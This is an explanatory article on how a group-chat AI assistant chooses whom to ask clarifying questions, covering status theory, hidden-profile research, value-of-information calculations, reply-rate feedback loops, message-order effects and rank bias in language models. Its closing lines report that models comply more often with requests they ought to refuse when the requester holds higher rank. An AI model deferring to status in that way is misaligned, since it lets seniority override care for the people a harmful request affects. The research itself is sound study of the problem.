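# Whom an AI assistant should question in a group: status, hierarchy and fairness

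## Why it matters whom an assistant asks

An AI assistant in a group conversation is a program that reads what several people write and does work for all of them. It is usually built on a large language model, a system that learns from text to produce text. Sometimes the assistant cannot act well on what the group has said so far and has to ask a clarifying question. The addressee is the person or people it asks. An assistant with several users, unlike one with a single user, has to choose the addressee, and that choice affects both how good the answer is and how much influence each person has.

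Suppose Ruth, the director, tells the assistant in a four-person work channel to "move the migration to the weekend". The migration will move a service to new machines and interrupt it for several hours. Ruth does not say whether she means Saturday daytime or Sunday night. Omar looks after the customers who will notice the interruption. Sam, a contractor, knows when the backup runs. Lena will work whichever shift the group chooses.

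Ruth's one sentence leaves four different things open.

| What is missing | The question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Which hours did Ruth have in mind? | Ruth |
| Fact | When does the backup run, and can the migration overlap with it? | Sam |
| Preference | Which slot suits the people it affects? | Omar for his customers, Lena for herself |
| Decision | Who has the right to pick the slot? | Whoever assigned responsibility for the migration, or a written rule |

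In practice, the rows overlap. Ruth may have had no particular hours in mind. If so, "which did you mean?" has no true answer, and she will reply by making a new decision without knowing the backup time or what Lena has planned for Sunday. An assistant that treats every gap as a gap in meaning will leave the speaker to settle all four questions while appearing to ask only one. The opposite mistake is to ask everyone in the channel what Ruth meant, which produces three guesses. A fact can also make the other questions less important. If the backup takes all of Sunday night, for example, Ruth's intention matters much less.

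### What a question gives the person who receives it

Asking someone a question gives them a turn to speak. Lena could write in the channel at any time, but unless the assistant asks her, she first has to judge whether her weekend is an appropriate subject in a thread the director started.

The person asked also helps define the issue. "Ruth, shall I book Sunday night?" makes the slot a matter of confirming a plan. "Omar, how would Saturday daytime affect your customers?" makes it a matter of customer service, and everyone who writes afterwards will be responding to Omar's answer. Because the others can see whom the assistant asked, the question also signals that this person's view counts. One such signal matters little, but an assistant that meets dozens of these gaps in a month and takes nearly all of them to Ruth keeps repeating it.

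Expectation states theory, which Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed at Stanford University from the 1950s on, explains how such small advantages add up and how status becomes influence among people who work together on a task. Status is the standing that others grant a person in a group because of rank, expertise, seniority or social category. At the start, the members do not know who will be good at the task. They use what they can see or have heard, such as job title, age, sex and schooling, to form expectations of how competent each person will be, mostly without noticing. Those expectations affect who gets chances to speak, who takes them, how favourably the others judge what each person says, and who gives way in a disagreement. Berger's group called a chance to speak an action opportunity, and a question put to a member is the clearest example. Each favourable judgement then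 confirms the expectation behind it, so an early ranking tends to last.

The theory also assumes that group members treat a status characteristic as relevant to the task unless something shows them that it isn't, so the burden of proof falls on the person with less status.

James Moore tested this in *Status and Influence in Small Group Interactions* (1968). His participants, women at a junior college, judged which colour covered more area in ambiguous patterns of black and white rectangles. Each woman made a first choice, saw what she believed was her partner's choice, and then made a final one. Moore made up the partner's choices so that they repeatedly disagreed with hers. He told some women that their partner was a Stanford student and others that she was at high school. Those who thought their partner was at Stanford gave up their first choice more often, even when Moore had said nothing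 to link schooling with skill at the task.

No partner ever spoke, so better arguments or a more confident manner cannot explain the result. It is therefore strong evidence that status alone influences people. But it supports only the last step of the theory, because Moore measured who gave way and his experiment had no speaking turns to allocate. Applying the theory to an assistant also requires assuming that people will interpret a program's choice of whom to address much as they interpret a colleague's.

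### What groups leave unsaid

Sam's knowledge might never reach the channel because Sam has low status. But this might happen even among equals, because groups spend more of their discussion on what everybody already knows than on what only one member knows. Psychologists call this the common-knowledge effect. They study it with the hidden-profile task, an experiment in which members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each holds privately.

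*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), describes the classic experiment. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president, and the full set of facts favoured one of them. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the experimenters divided the candidate's good points among the members, so each member saw a weaker applicant. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though they had all the facts between them and could discuss them.

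Part of the explanation is arithmetic, and Stasser and Titus later built a model on it. Suppose that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. This gap appears even if nobody hides anything or disregards anyone. In Ruth's channel, everyone knows the migration will happen at the weekend, but only Sam knows the backup time. Asking Sam raises his $p$ for that fact almost to 1, while asking Ruth leaves it unchanged, or lowers it if a contractor hesitates to interrupt the assistant and the director.

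The same failure occurs in text chat. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a hiring task with one correct candidate. For each candidate, every participant saw four attributes that the whole group saw and two that nobody else saw. Participants knew how to recognise the right candidate and would earn a bonus if all three voted for that person, so they had good reason to share what they knew. Of the 46 groups without an AI facilitator, 15 (32.6%) agreed on the correct candidate. On average, the 46 groups brought up 1.7 of the six private attributes that would have identified the best candidate. Córdova and colleagues list unequal participation among the known causes of such failures. When someone says little, what only that person knows stays out of the discussion.

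All these experiments have a right answer that the experimenter built in. The backup time has a right answer too, but Lena's preference doesn't, since no amount of pooled information will show that her Sunday night matters less than a Saturday outage for Omar's customers. The research on hidden profiles therefore gives a strong reason to take questions of fact to whoever knows the answer, but it doesn't show how to weigh people's interests against each other.

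### Status, authority, expertise and stake

It is easy to treat Ruth as the natural addressee because several things seem to coincide in her. They are separable.

Authority is a recognised right to decide a given matter, and it is narrower than status. Ruth may have authority over the date of the migration but not over whether Lena can be made to work at night, which may depend on a contract. Her colleagues may still defer to her on both, but on the night work they would be deferring only to her status. Expertise is knowledge that bears on the matter at hand. It often brings status, but Sam has the decisive knowledge here and, as a contractor, probably the least standing of the four. A stake is what a participant stands to gain or lose from the decision. Lena's stake is her own weekend. Omar's is mostly that of customers who are not in the channel, so he can report it but may misjudge it.

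A formal model makes the differences easier to see. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with several users as choosing the action $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i} w_i\,U_i(a;\,C_i,\,p_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in\mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}},\Pi).$$

Here $U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, $C_i$ is that user's private context, $p_i$ is the user's level of authority (a different $p$ from the probability above), and $w_i$ is the weight of the user's interests. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the actions that an explicit policy $\Pi$ permits, given the shared context $C^{\text{share}}$. Such a policy might forbid the assistant to satisfy a junior person's request when it conflicts with a request from someone with more authority.

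This formula includes three of the four notions. Authority is $p_i$, together with the rules of precedence in $\Pi$. Expertise is part of $C_i$, as something Sam knows and the assistant does not. A stake is the amount by which $U_i$ changes between Saturday daytime and Sunday night. Status has no term, beyond whatever authority and expertise go with it, but it can still affect the result. Yang and colleagues point out that today's models learn no rule for conflicts between users, because developers train them as if they had one user, and suggest that models may favour assertive wording or frequent roles instead.

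Someone also has to choose the weights $w_i$. Yang and colleagues fixed them in advance for their tests and left the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. Nobody has written down weights for Ruth's channel, but if the assistant books Sunday night on Ruth's reply alone, it in effect sets Lena's weight to zero, whether or not anybody intended that.

### Shared assistants in use in 2026

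In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats, in which a member could invite up to twenty people into a conversation with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to respond and when to stay quiet. OpenAI did not describe ChatGPT asking members questions unprompted. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains that nobody can create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, but members elsewhere can keep writing for now. OpenAI has turned to shared work instead. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT was also coming to the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams. People there mention ChatGPT by name to give it a task, according to *OpenAI prezanton ChatGPT Spaces* from the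 Albanian news site Mesazhi.

Claude Tag, from the AI company Anthropic, is closer to the assistant in Ruth's channel. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026) describes a single Claude shared by everyone in a Slack channel, with an optional "ambient" mode in which it follows up on threads that have gone quiet. It is still in public beta for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. Claude can speak without being mentioned, and Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains how members can prevent this. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* describes a different default, in which Claude waits for someone to tag it, which is probably how the product worked at launch.

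Speaking up is different from asking a question. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) lists four moves that an August 2026 update gave Claude when it reads a channel: reply, start deeper work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Asking a member a question is not on the list. Anthropic grades these choices partly on whether a person would be better suited to respond, but that criterion helps decide when Claude should stay out of a conversation, not whom it should ask. Claude does ask questions once it has a task. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* says Claude will ask for input during long jobs and tag people back when something needs a decision. Claude will also follow up with people when told to: in a sample prompt from Anthropic's *Track projects and chase approvals*, a member tells Claude to nudge a design's reviewers after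 two weekdays without a reply.

Microsoft's Facilitator, an agent for scheduled Teams meetings, comes nearest to asking an unprompted clarifying question. According to Microsoft, it prompts participants to define the meeting's goals if it finds no agenda. The prompt goes to the whole meeting, so in effect whoever speaks first answers it. Microsoft says Facilitator also mentions absent participants in the chat when their names have come up several times. *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams* (Rustemeyer, 2025) adds that it recaps decisions and open questions halfway through and again before the end. Microsoft is moving toward unprompted agents in chat too. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, it presented Autopilot, a personal agent that can watch Teams channels and carry a project forward without waiting for a prompt, according to *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot,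 l’agente che lavora senza prompt* (TecnoAndroid, 2026).

Anthropic and Microsoft thus describe in some detail when their assistants speak, but they give no rule for choosing which member to address. Other settings limit whom the assistant can ask. Claude Tag is off by default in any channel that includes guest accounts, and it never works in channels shared with another company. If Sam has a guest account, as contractors often do, an administrator must switch the assistant on for his channel. If the team leaves Sam out of the channel to avoid this step, the assistant cannot ask the only person who knows about the backup. Similarly, external participants cannot see Facilitator's live updates and notes.

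Claude may not see a fact even if Sam has posted it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, when someone tags Claude partway into an existing thread, it receives at most 50 messages, counted from the start of the thread. In a long thread, those messages will always include Ruth's opening instruction but may leave out Sam's late remark about the backup.

Claude Tag also lets anyone in the channel redirect a running task by replying in its thread, and the person who started the task has no more say over it than anyone else. Lena could write "make it Saturday" under Ruth's request, and the session would treat that as a new instruction. Everyone has the same formal right to do this, but if expectation states theory is correct, Ruth and Omar will use it more freely than Lena or Sam.

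## Working out what is missing and who can supply it

Because vendors publish no rule for choosing an addressee, whoever designs an assistant has to supply one. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State the gap as a set of possibilities that would call for different actions.
2. Decide whether it is a gap in meaning, fact, preference or decision.
3. List the people who could fill it.
4. Estimate how much each person's answer would improve the outcome.
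5. Ask the person whose answer is worth most, or act without asking if no answer is worth the interruption.

Before asking anyone, the assistant should state exactly what it doesn't know. "The backup runs on either Saturday or Sunday, and the migration must avoid it" gives it a specific question to ask, while "Something is unclear about the migration" does not. The answer matters here because each possibility rules out a different slot. If both led to the same booking, the assistant could make it without asking anyone. A precise statement also makes it easier to see what the assistant can look up. If it can open the backup schedule, it doesn't need to ask Sam.

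For the second step, it helps to consider what would make an answer wrong. An answer about what Ruth meant is wrong if it doesn't match what she had in mind. An answer about the backup is wrong if it doesn't match the schedule, whoever gives it. If Lena says she would rather work on Saturday, her colleagues can't correct her. A decision can fail because it is unwise or because the person who made it had no right to. "When should the migration run?" mixes all four kinds of question, so whoever replies first will answer for everybody else. The assistant should split it up before asking anyone.

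### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of an answer by the loss it prevents, which is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

$$V=\min_a \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s)\;-\;\sum_y P(y)\,\min_a \sum_s P(s\mid y)\,L(a,s).$$

Here $s$ is the unknown fact (the day of the backup), $a$ is the action (the slot the assistant books), $y$ is the answer the assistant might hear, and $L(a,s)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when $s$ is true.

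Suppose a clash with the backup counts as a loss of 100, in whatever unit the team cares about, and avoiding one counts as a loss of 0. The assistant believes that the backup runs on Saturday with probability 0.4 and otherwise on Sunday. If it doesn't ask, it should book Saturday, which has an expected loss of 40, compared with 60 for Sunday. Sam knows which day the backup runs. Once he answers, the assistant can avoid the clash, so the expected loss falls to 0 and asking him is worth 40.

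Ruth is right 70% of the time, whichever day the backup is on. If she says Saturday, the probability of Saturday rises from 40% to 61%, and the assistant should book Sunday. If she says Sunday, the probability of Saturday falls to 22%, and the assistant should keep to Saturday. Since it follows her answer either way, it will be wrong 30% of the time. Asking her therefore cuts the expected loss from 40 to 30 and is worth 10.

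If Ruth were right only 60% of the time, asking her would be worth nothing, because an answer of "Saturday" would raise the probability to exactly 50%, which gives the assistant no reason to change its booking. The values also depend on what the assistant has already heard, so it has to recalculate them after every reply. Ruth's view of the backup is worth nothing once Sam has answered, but Sam's is still worth 30 on average if Ruth answers first.

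*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea, which goes back to the 1960s, into a rule for assistants built on language models. The model estimates how likely each possible answer to a question is and how it would change the best action. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for interrupting the user, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. If the penalty for interrupting is 5, asking Sam is still worth 35. If the penalty for a clash were only 4, even a perfect answer from Sam would save just 1.6 on average, so the assistant should book Saturday without asking.

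Dong and colleagues tried the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it did badly when the penalty for each question was high. In one set of games with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lost to the best alternative at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it would have done better to ask nothing.

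The rule also depends on probabilities that the model itself supplies, and Dong and colleagues found these less reliable for diseases than for animals. In Ruth's channel, the assistant would have to guess both the 0.4 and Ruth's 70%. I expect those guesses to cause more trouble than the arithmetic.

Every experiment also had a single user, so the rule chose only what to ask, not whom. Extending it to a group means treating each combination of person and question as a separate option with its own value and burden, and lowering that value when the person may not reply in time.

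### Finding the person who knows

Sam's answer is worth 40 only if the assistant can find out that Sam is the person to ask. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark that tests this skill. The benchmark turns existing databases into fictitious organisations of 2 to 20 people and divides the documents among them. One member puts a question to an agent, a language model that can search that member's own documents, look through short and sometimes vague descriptions of the colleagues, and write to colleagues one at a time. Another language model plays the colleagues.

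On 500 questions about the databases, the agent did best with GPT-4 Turbo:

| Strategy | Answer score (out of 100) | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Contact selected colleagues | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| Message everyone once | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Contact nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| Ideal agent (calculated) | 100 | 7.0 |

The agent that messaged everyone sent more messages and produced worse answers. But Jhamtani and colleagues steered it to send everyone the user's original question, once, so this is not a clean test of asking widely. A colleague who held half of the relevant data might have been unable to answer the question in that form.

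They also examined 40 cases in which the selective agent's answer was wrong or incomplete. In 30% of them, the agent missed someone relevant and gave an incorrect answer. In another 20%, it missed someone relevant but told the user that it could not get all the information. In 25%, it worded its question so badly or so narrowly that colleagues concluded they had nothing to offer. In a further 10%, it made errors in using its tools, such as never searching for people. Half of these failures came from missing a person, but an agent that asks the right person can still fail if it words the question badly. For example, Sam may say he knows nothing about "the Sunday maintenance window" if he thinks of it as the backup.

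The agent scored only 38 on questions where the description named a colleague who didn't have the information but knew who did. Referrals matter in real groups because, as the value calculation shows, a poor source for a fact can still be the best person to ask first. Suppose the assistant doesn't know who runs the backup, but Ruth does. Asking her for the day is worth 10. Asking her who would know leads to Sam and the full 40, which is worth 30 after two interruptions at 5 each.

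PeopleJoin's models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Phi-3) are now old. Its conversations are all one-to-one, and Jhamtani et al. note that it leaves out how quickly and reliably coworkers respond, how busy they are, and the social dynamics of an organisation.

Newer models are better at this, but the task remains hard. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested four OpenAI models, from gpt-5.2 to gpt-5.6-sol, on 18 customer-service tasks. In one version, the agent worked through a single intermediary whose abilities it knew. In another, the same knowledge and tools were divided among six participants, none of whom announced what they could do. Average success fell from 74% to 45%. The drop was 63 percentage points for gpt-5.2 and 11 for gpt-5.6-sol. With so few tasks, the smaller drop cannot be distinguished from no drop, but gpt-5.6-sol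 still succeeded only 65% of the time. With six participants, the agents asked 5.4 to 7.3 questions per trial of someone who could not answer, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 with one intermediary.

The main difficulty was getting the right participant to help, rather than finding them. Every model contacted the holder of a needed tool at least 62% of the time, but gpt-5.2 got that participant to do what was needed only 27% of the time, while gpt-5.6-sol did so 75% of the time. A language model also played the participants, so Hsu and Lu cannot tell whether a bad request or a bad reply caused a given failure. The participants never referred the agent to one another. Ruth's channel should be easier in this respect, because Omar can write "ask Sam".

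### Choosing respondents by information gain

Research on preference elicitation, which tries to learn what people want from as few questions as possible, often chooses the next question by expected information gain, the amount an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty. This differs from the value of the answer because uncertainty can shrink without changing what the system does. If Ruth is right 60% of the time, her answer removes about 0.03 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the backup but is worth nothing.

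Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, apply the idea to choosing a person. They model how much person $i$ likes option $j$ as

$$u_{ij}=\delta_j+\vec{x}_i B\,\vec{z}_j^{\,T}+\epsilon_{ij},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the option's general appeal, $\vec{x}_i$ describes the person (by age, for example), $\vec{z}_j$ describes the option (by price, for example), $B$ captures how the two interact, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. After each reply, the system re-estimates $\delta$ and $B$. It then works out what kind of person would now be most informative and asks someone of that kind to rank all the options. When the goal is a ranking for the whole group, one of their criteria looks for the pair of options whose order is least certain and picks the person most likely to settle it.

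In simulated groups whose members had much in common, this criterion beat choosing people at random, but the difference was statistically significant only for some numbers of respondents. A standard measure of information gain did worse than random choice in these groups. On real sushi rankings, no method recovered the group's ranking well.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, choose the pair of person and question that offers the most information per unit of cost. To estimate costs, they timed 408 online workers ranking hotels. They then simulated five people who had to make a decision and twenty others who could answer questions. Their method predicted the five deciders' choice as accurately as random questioning did, for 20% to 23.5% less money.

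In that simulation, the system never asked the deciders anything. Its motivating example is a hiring panel with too many candidates to rank, so the system asks other employees and infers what the panel would want. It uses the employees' answers only as evidence of the panel's preferences, so a person can answer many questions without having a say in the decision.

More recent systems can also estimate some people's preferences without asking them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, use a language model to choose the question and a second model to group people with similar attributes and past answers. The system asks one representative of each group and predicts what the others would have said. On one survey dataset, it improved prediction accuracy by more than 12% in relative terms when it could ask only a tenth of the people. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient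 Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) treats all respondents as one source and estimates their overall preferences rather than each person's.

The objective in all this work is an accurate estimate, not fairness among the people asked. A system with that objective has a reason to skip anyone whose answer it can predict. If Lena has agreed with Omar five times, the efficient choice is to ask Omar and fill in Lena's answer. She would hardly notice this in a survey of thousands, but in a channel of four, everyone can see that the assistant asked Omar, and Lena loses the chance to say that she disagrees this time.

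### Returning a question to the person who raised the idea

A much simpler rule works for some questions. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a discussion system for engineering and science students in which an AI facilitator, running on GPT-4o, decides who answers each question. If the question names someone, that person answers. If it concerns a particular idea, the facilitator calls on whoever proposed it or added a related comment. Otherwise the facilitator answers the question itself or picks a participant at random. Each question gets one answer.

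Seo and colleagues tested the system with 45 students in 15 groups of three, together with three AI participants. They evaluated it through surveys, peer ratings, discussion logs and interviews, but did not test this rule separately from the rest of the system.

In Ruth's channel, an assistant following the rule would correctly ask Ruth, "Which hours did you mean?" It would also ask her, "Can the migration overlap with the backup?", because the migration was her idea, although Sam knows the answer. The rule's fallbacks work even less well for clarifying questions. If the assistant answers its own question, it is acting on a guess. If it picks one of the four people at random, and Omar and Lena know nothing about the backup, asking is worth 12.5 on average, compared with 40 for asking Sam. One answer per question is enough for a fact, but Omar cannot answer for Lena about her weekend.

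### Knowing the answer and being entitled to be asked

The value calculation can rank Sam above Ruth because both would be answering the same factual question, but it cannot show who has the right to choose the slot. Hsu and Lu treat authority separately from knowledge, but by authority they mean the ability to carry out an action, not the right to decide on it.

The same limit applies to preferences. If the loss $L$ counts only clashes with the backup, Lena's answer is worth zero. The designer can add her weekend to $L$, but must then decide how much weight to give it. Even then, the assistant may not ask her. Suppose the wrong day for Lena counts as a loss of 20, the backup no longer matters, and the assistant is 95% sure that she prefers Saturday. Asking her would reduce the loss by 1 on average, but the interruption would add 5, so the assistant would book Saturday without asking. If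 her contract requires her consent for weekend work, the assistant has to ask her however sure it is of the answer.

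## How an assistant can come to favour senior, talkative and responsive members

An assistant could follow the five steps above and still take most of its questions to Ruth. The steps depend on estimates of how likely each person is to reply, how much they know and what they have already contributed. Errors in those estimates can favour people who answer quickly, write a lot or hold a senior title. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens with quick replies. The evidence on talkativeness and seniority comes from experiments on related behaviour in language models, so applying it to whom an assistant questions is an inference.

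### Quick replies

The calculation so far assumes that everyone answers. Suppose the assistant must book the slot by five o'clock, and it estimates from its records that Sam has a 20% chance of replying by then and Ruth a 90% chance. A late answer is worth nothing, so asking Sam is now worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, and asking Ruth is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The assistant therefore asks Ruth, although she is wrong about the backup three times in ten.

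If the estimates are right and the assistant can ask only one person, this is the correct choice. But the 20% may rest on very little evidence. Suppose the assistant has asked Sam five questions and received one answer in time. Someone who usually answers half of all questions in time would still have about a 19% chance of answering at most one out of five. If that is Sam's true rate, asking him is worth 20, more than twice as much as asking Ruth. The assistant won't find this out, because it has stopped asking him and his record stays at one in five.

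Computer scientists call this a failure of greedy learning. A greedy learner always takes the option that looks best on its records so far, and it gets new records only for the options it takes. The textbook case is a gambler with several slot machines who loses a few coins in the best one, moves to another and never goes back. If the assistant overestimates Ruth's reply rate, it keeps asking her, sees her miss deadlines and corrects the figure. If it underestimates Sam's, it gets no new records that could correct the mistake. The errors that remain over time therefore tend to be underestimates.

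Sam needs a reply rate of only 22.5% to rank equal with Ruth. If he had answered one more of the first five questions, the assistant would still have considered him for later ones.

The standard remedy is to ask Sam occasionally anyway. Suppose the assistant sends one in ten questions of this kind to the person it would otherwise pass over. If Sam answers the first of these trial questions, his record becomes two in six, or 33%, and the assistant goes back to asking him. His record also rises above 22.5% if he first answers on the second or third trial question. Someone who replies half the time has an 87.5% chance of answering at least one of three trial questions. Once Sam has done so, the assistant gains 11 on each question it sends to him instead of Ruth.

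If Sam's true rate is 20% after all, each trial question loses 1 in value on average, because the assistant gives up a value of 9 for a value of 8. There is also a 49% chance that he answers at least one of the three and the assistant goes back to preferring him when it shouldn't. That error corrects itself, because the assistant then asks him regularly and sees how often he fails to reply. But the trials have to continue indefinitely, because Sam could have another unlucky run next spring, and one earlier round would not protect him then.

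Three trials at this pace take thirty questions, perhaps a month's worth in a busy channel. If Sam really replies half the time, the assistant loses 11 on each of the 27 questions it sends to Ruth during that time. It would do better to run more trials early, when it has few records.

A common refinement does this automatically by ranking people on the highest reply rate that their records still make plausible. Sam's one answer to five questions is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to 72%, which would make asking him worth about 29. The assistant therefore asks him, and his highest plausible rate falls only as he misses more questions. The drawback is that if Sam's true rate is 20%, the value of asking him is so close to the value of asking Ruth that the assistant would probably ask him well over a hundred times before giving up.

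The loop starts only because the assistant limits itself to asking one person, however, and it may not need to. If it asks both at once, it gets Sam's answer 20% of the time and can usually fall back on Ruth's the rest of the time. Assuming that their replies are independent, this is worth 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 15.2, or 5.2 after subtracting 5 for each of the two interruptions. Asking Ruth alone is worth 4 after the interruption, and asking Sam alone is worth 3. So the assistant should ask both even on its pessimistic estimate of Sam, and it then also learns about his reply rate without any extra interruptions.

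A reply rate also depends on when the assistant asks and how long it waits. If Sam, a contractor, works mornings and the assistant writes to him at four with a deadline of five, it will record him as unresponsive, even though he might have replied reliably if asked at nine. An assistant that treats late answers as no answer loses the evidence that would show whether someone is unresponsive or was asked at a bad time. It will tend to underrate part-time staff, colleagues in other time zones and anyone who works away from a screen. This doesn't always benefit the most senior person, since many directors are slow to answer. In their channels, an assistant that relies on reply rates would favour someone like Omar if he keeps the chat open all day.

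If the assistant never asks Sam anything, he has less reason to watch the channel, and his true reply rate may fall towards the assistant's estimate. An auditor who then checked the assistant's records would find them accurate.

The arithmetic applies to any assistant that ranks people by expected value and learns only from those it asks. We can only guess whether commercial assistants work this way, and the PeopleJoin tests could not have revealed the loop because they did not account for reply rates. A language model might develop the same bias without keeping explicit records. In the threads it reads, Ruth answers within minutes and Sam doesn't answer, so a model that continues the pattern would address Ruth.

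### Long and early messages

A chat model receives its input as a series of messages, each with a role. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier turns, and the user role holds what the person wrote. This works well for one person, but in a group channel the product has to fit everyone into the user role.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with a format that gives each participant a separate role. The interfaces they evaluated offered no such roles, so they merged all the participants' messages into one user text, in which only labels showed who had written what. They tried a phrase with "says", a name followed by a colon, and explicit tags. The choice of label made little difference in their tests of whether a model keeps restricted information from unauthorised people.

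People who write more take up more of the text the model reads. If Ruth has written 420 words in the thread, Omar 300, Lena 60 and Sam 20, more than half of the group's words are Ruth's and 2.5% are Sam's. The format doesn't correct for this. A model may plausibly treat the people who write most as the people to talk to. Yang and colleagues suspect that models favour frequent roles, but they did not measure this.

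An assistant that estimated the value of answers well would often question the quiet members instead. Ruth and Omar have already said much of what they know, so another answer from either will often add little. Sam has said only 20 words, so most of what he knows is still unsaid. Only a test can show whether a given model chooses people this way or favours whoever has said the most.

If the assistant does favour people who write more, the effect depends on how strongly it favours them, because each person it asks replies with another message and so gains a larger share of the thread. In a thread of ten messages, Ruth might have written four, Omar three, Lena two and Sam one. If the assistant always asks whoever has written most, after ten more replies Ruth will have written 14 of the 20 messages, and Sam's share will have fallen from 10% to 5%. If it instead picks each person with a probability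 equal to their share of the messages, Sam's expected share stays at 10% however long the thread runs, and the initial gap stays the same on average. Both rules are illustrations, and a real model may follow neither.

There is better evidence about the order of messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave language models tasks with contradictory instructions. In one task, the model had to write data for a program, and each instruction demanded a different capitalisation style for the field names. Code then checked which instruction the model had followed. The full study covered 1,080 scenarios and almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. Most models ran both with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, which made 26 configurations.

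In one experiment, Laddha and colleagues gave models two conflicting lines and varied only their order and whether they shared a message. When both lines were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the configuration. That share fell to between 23% and 63% when each line had its own message, and in 16 of the 26 configurations the models followed the later message more often than the earlier one.

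This order effect matters for a product that merges a whole channel into one user message. If Ruth opens with "Sunday night" and Lena later writes "please make it Saturday", an effect of this size would usually favour Ruth. If the product sends each contribution as a separate message, Ruth loses much of that advantage, and with some models Lena gains one. The same conversation could therefore turn out differently because of a formatting choice that nobody in the channel knows about.

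But applying this experiment to a group chat is an inference. Laddha and colleagues used conflicting lines from sources that an AI agent meets in a software system, such as the operator's policy, a configuration file, a tool's result and a saved note, rather than from coworkers. The experiment on shared and separate messages set a user's instruction against a note from an earlier session. Neither line carried a person's name or title, and the two contradicted each other directly. In a real thread, dozens of messages may separate Ruth's remark from Lena's, and Lena may phrase hers as a wish. The experiment also measured which instruction the model followed, not whom it would ask about the conflict.

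Laddha and colleagues also searched the replies that had picked one side of a two-way conflict for words that flagged or hedged it. In every configuration, fewer than 3% of these replies contained such words. An assistant that silently resolves a contradiction never chooses whom to question, so it can accept Ruth's version without anyone asking her anything. The figure excludes replies that picked neither side, so it would not capture cases where a model stopped to ask a question.

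Some products also cut text before the model reads it. Claude Tag's 50-message limit, for example, gives early speakers in a long thread an advantage that no change to the model could remove.

### Senior titles

A job title may affect a model even when the person who holds it writes briefly and answers slowly. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested this by having a language model play both sides of a conversation between people of unequal rank. It used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, manager and employee, and lead developer and junior developer.

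The persuasion test used the opening of a persuasive conversation from an existing collection, which the two characters then continued. The persuader had the higher rank in half of the set-ups and the lower rank in the other half. GPT-5 judged whether the other character had at least partly changed its mind. The test left out three of the 14 pairs because the collection had no suitable topic for them.

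| Model | Persuaded by lower-ranking speaker | Persuaded by higher-ranking speaker | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

The higher-ranking speaker did better with every model. Vijjini and colleagues mark the difference for Llama 3.1 8B as statistically significant. GPT-5's difference of 2.5 points is much less certain. At these rates, a gap of that size needs about 1,700 independent conversations in each condition to be significant at the usual 5% level. Vijjini and colleagues describe running ten for each pair of roles, which comes to far fewer. The difference has the same direction in all six models, which gives it some support, but the models shared the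 same topics and the same judge, so their results are not independent. Human raters agreed with that judge in roughly four out of five cases.

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less susceptible to rank, but their own figures make this uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate for higher-ranking speakers is 18.5% in the main results but between 20.9% and 22.5% in the appendix, depending on conversation length. With the appendix figures, the gap for the large Llama model is more than 5 points, close to that of the small one.

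In tests of requests that a model ought to refuse, GPT-5 complied with 5.2% when the requester had the lower rank and 7.4% when the requester had the higher rank. The other models showed the same tendency.

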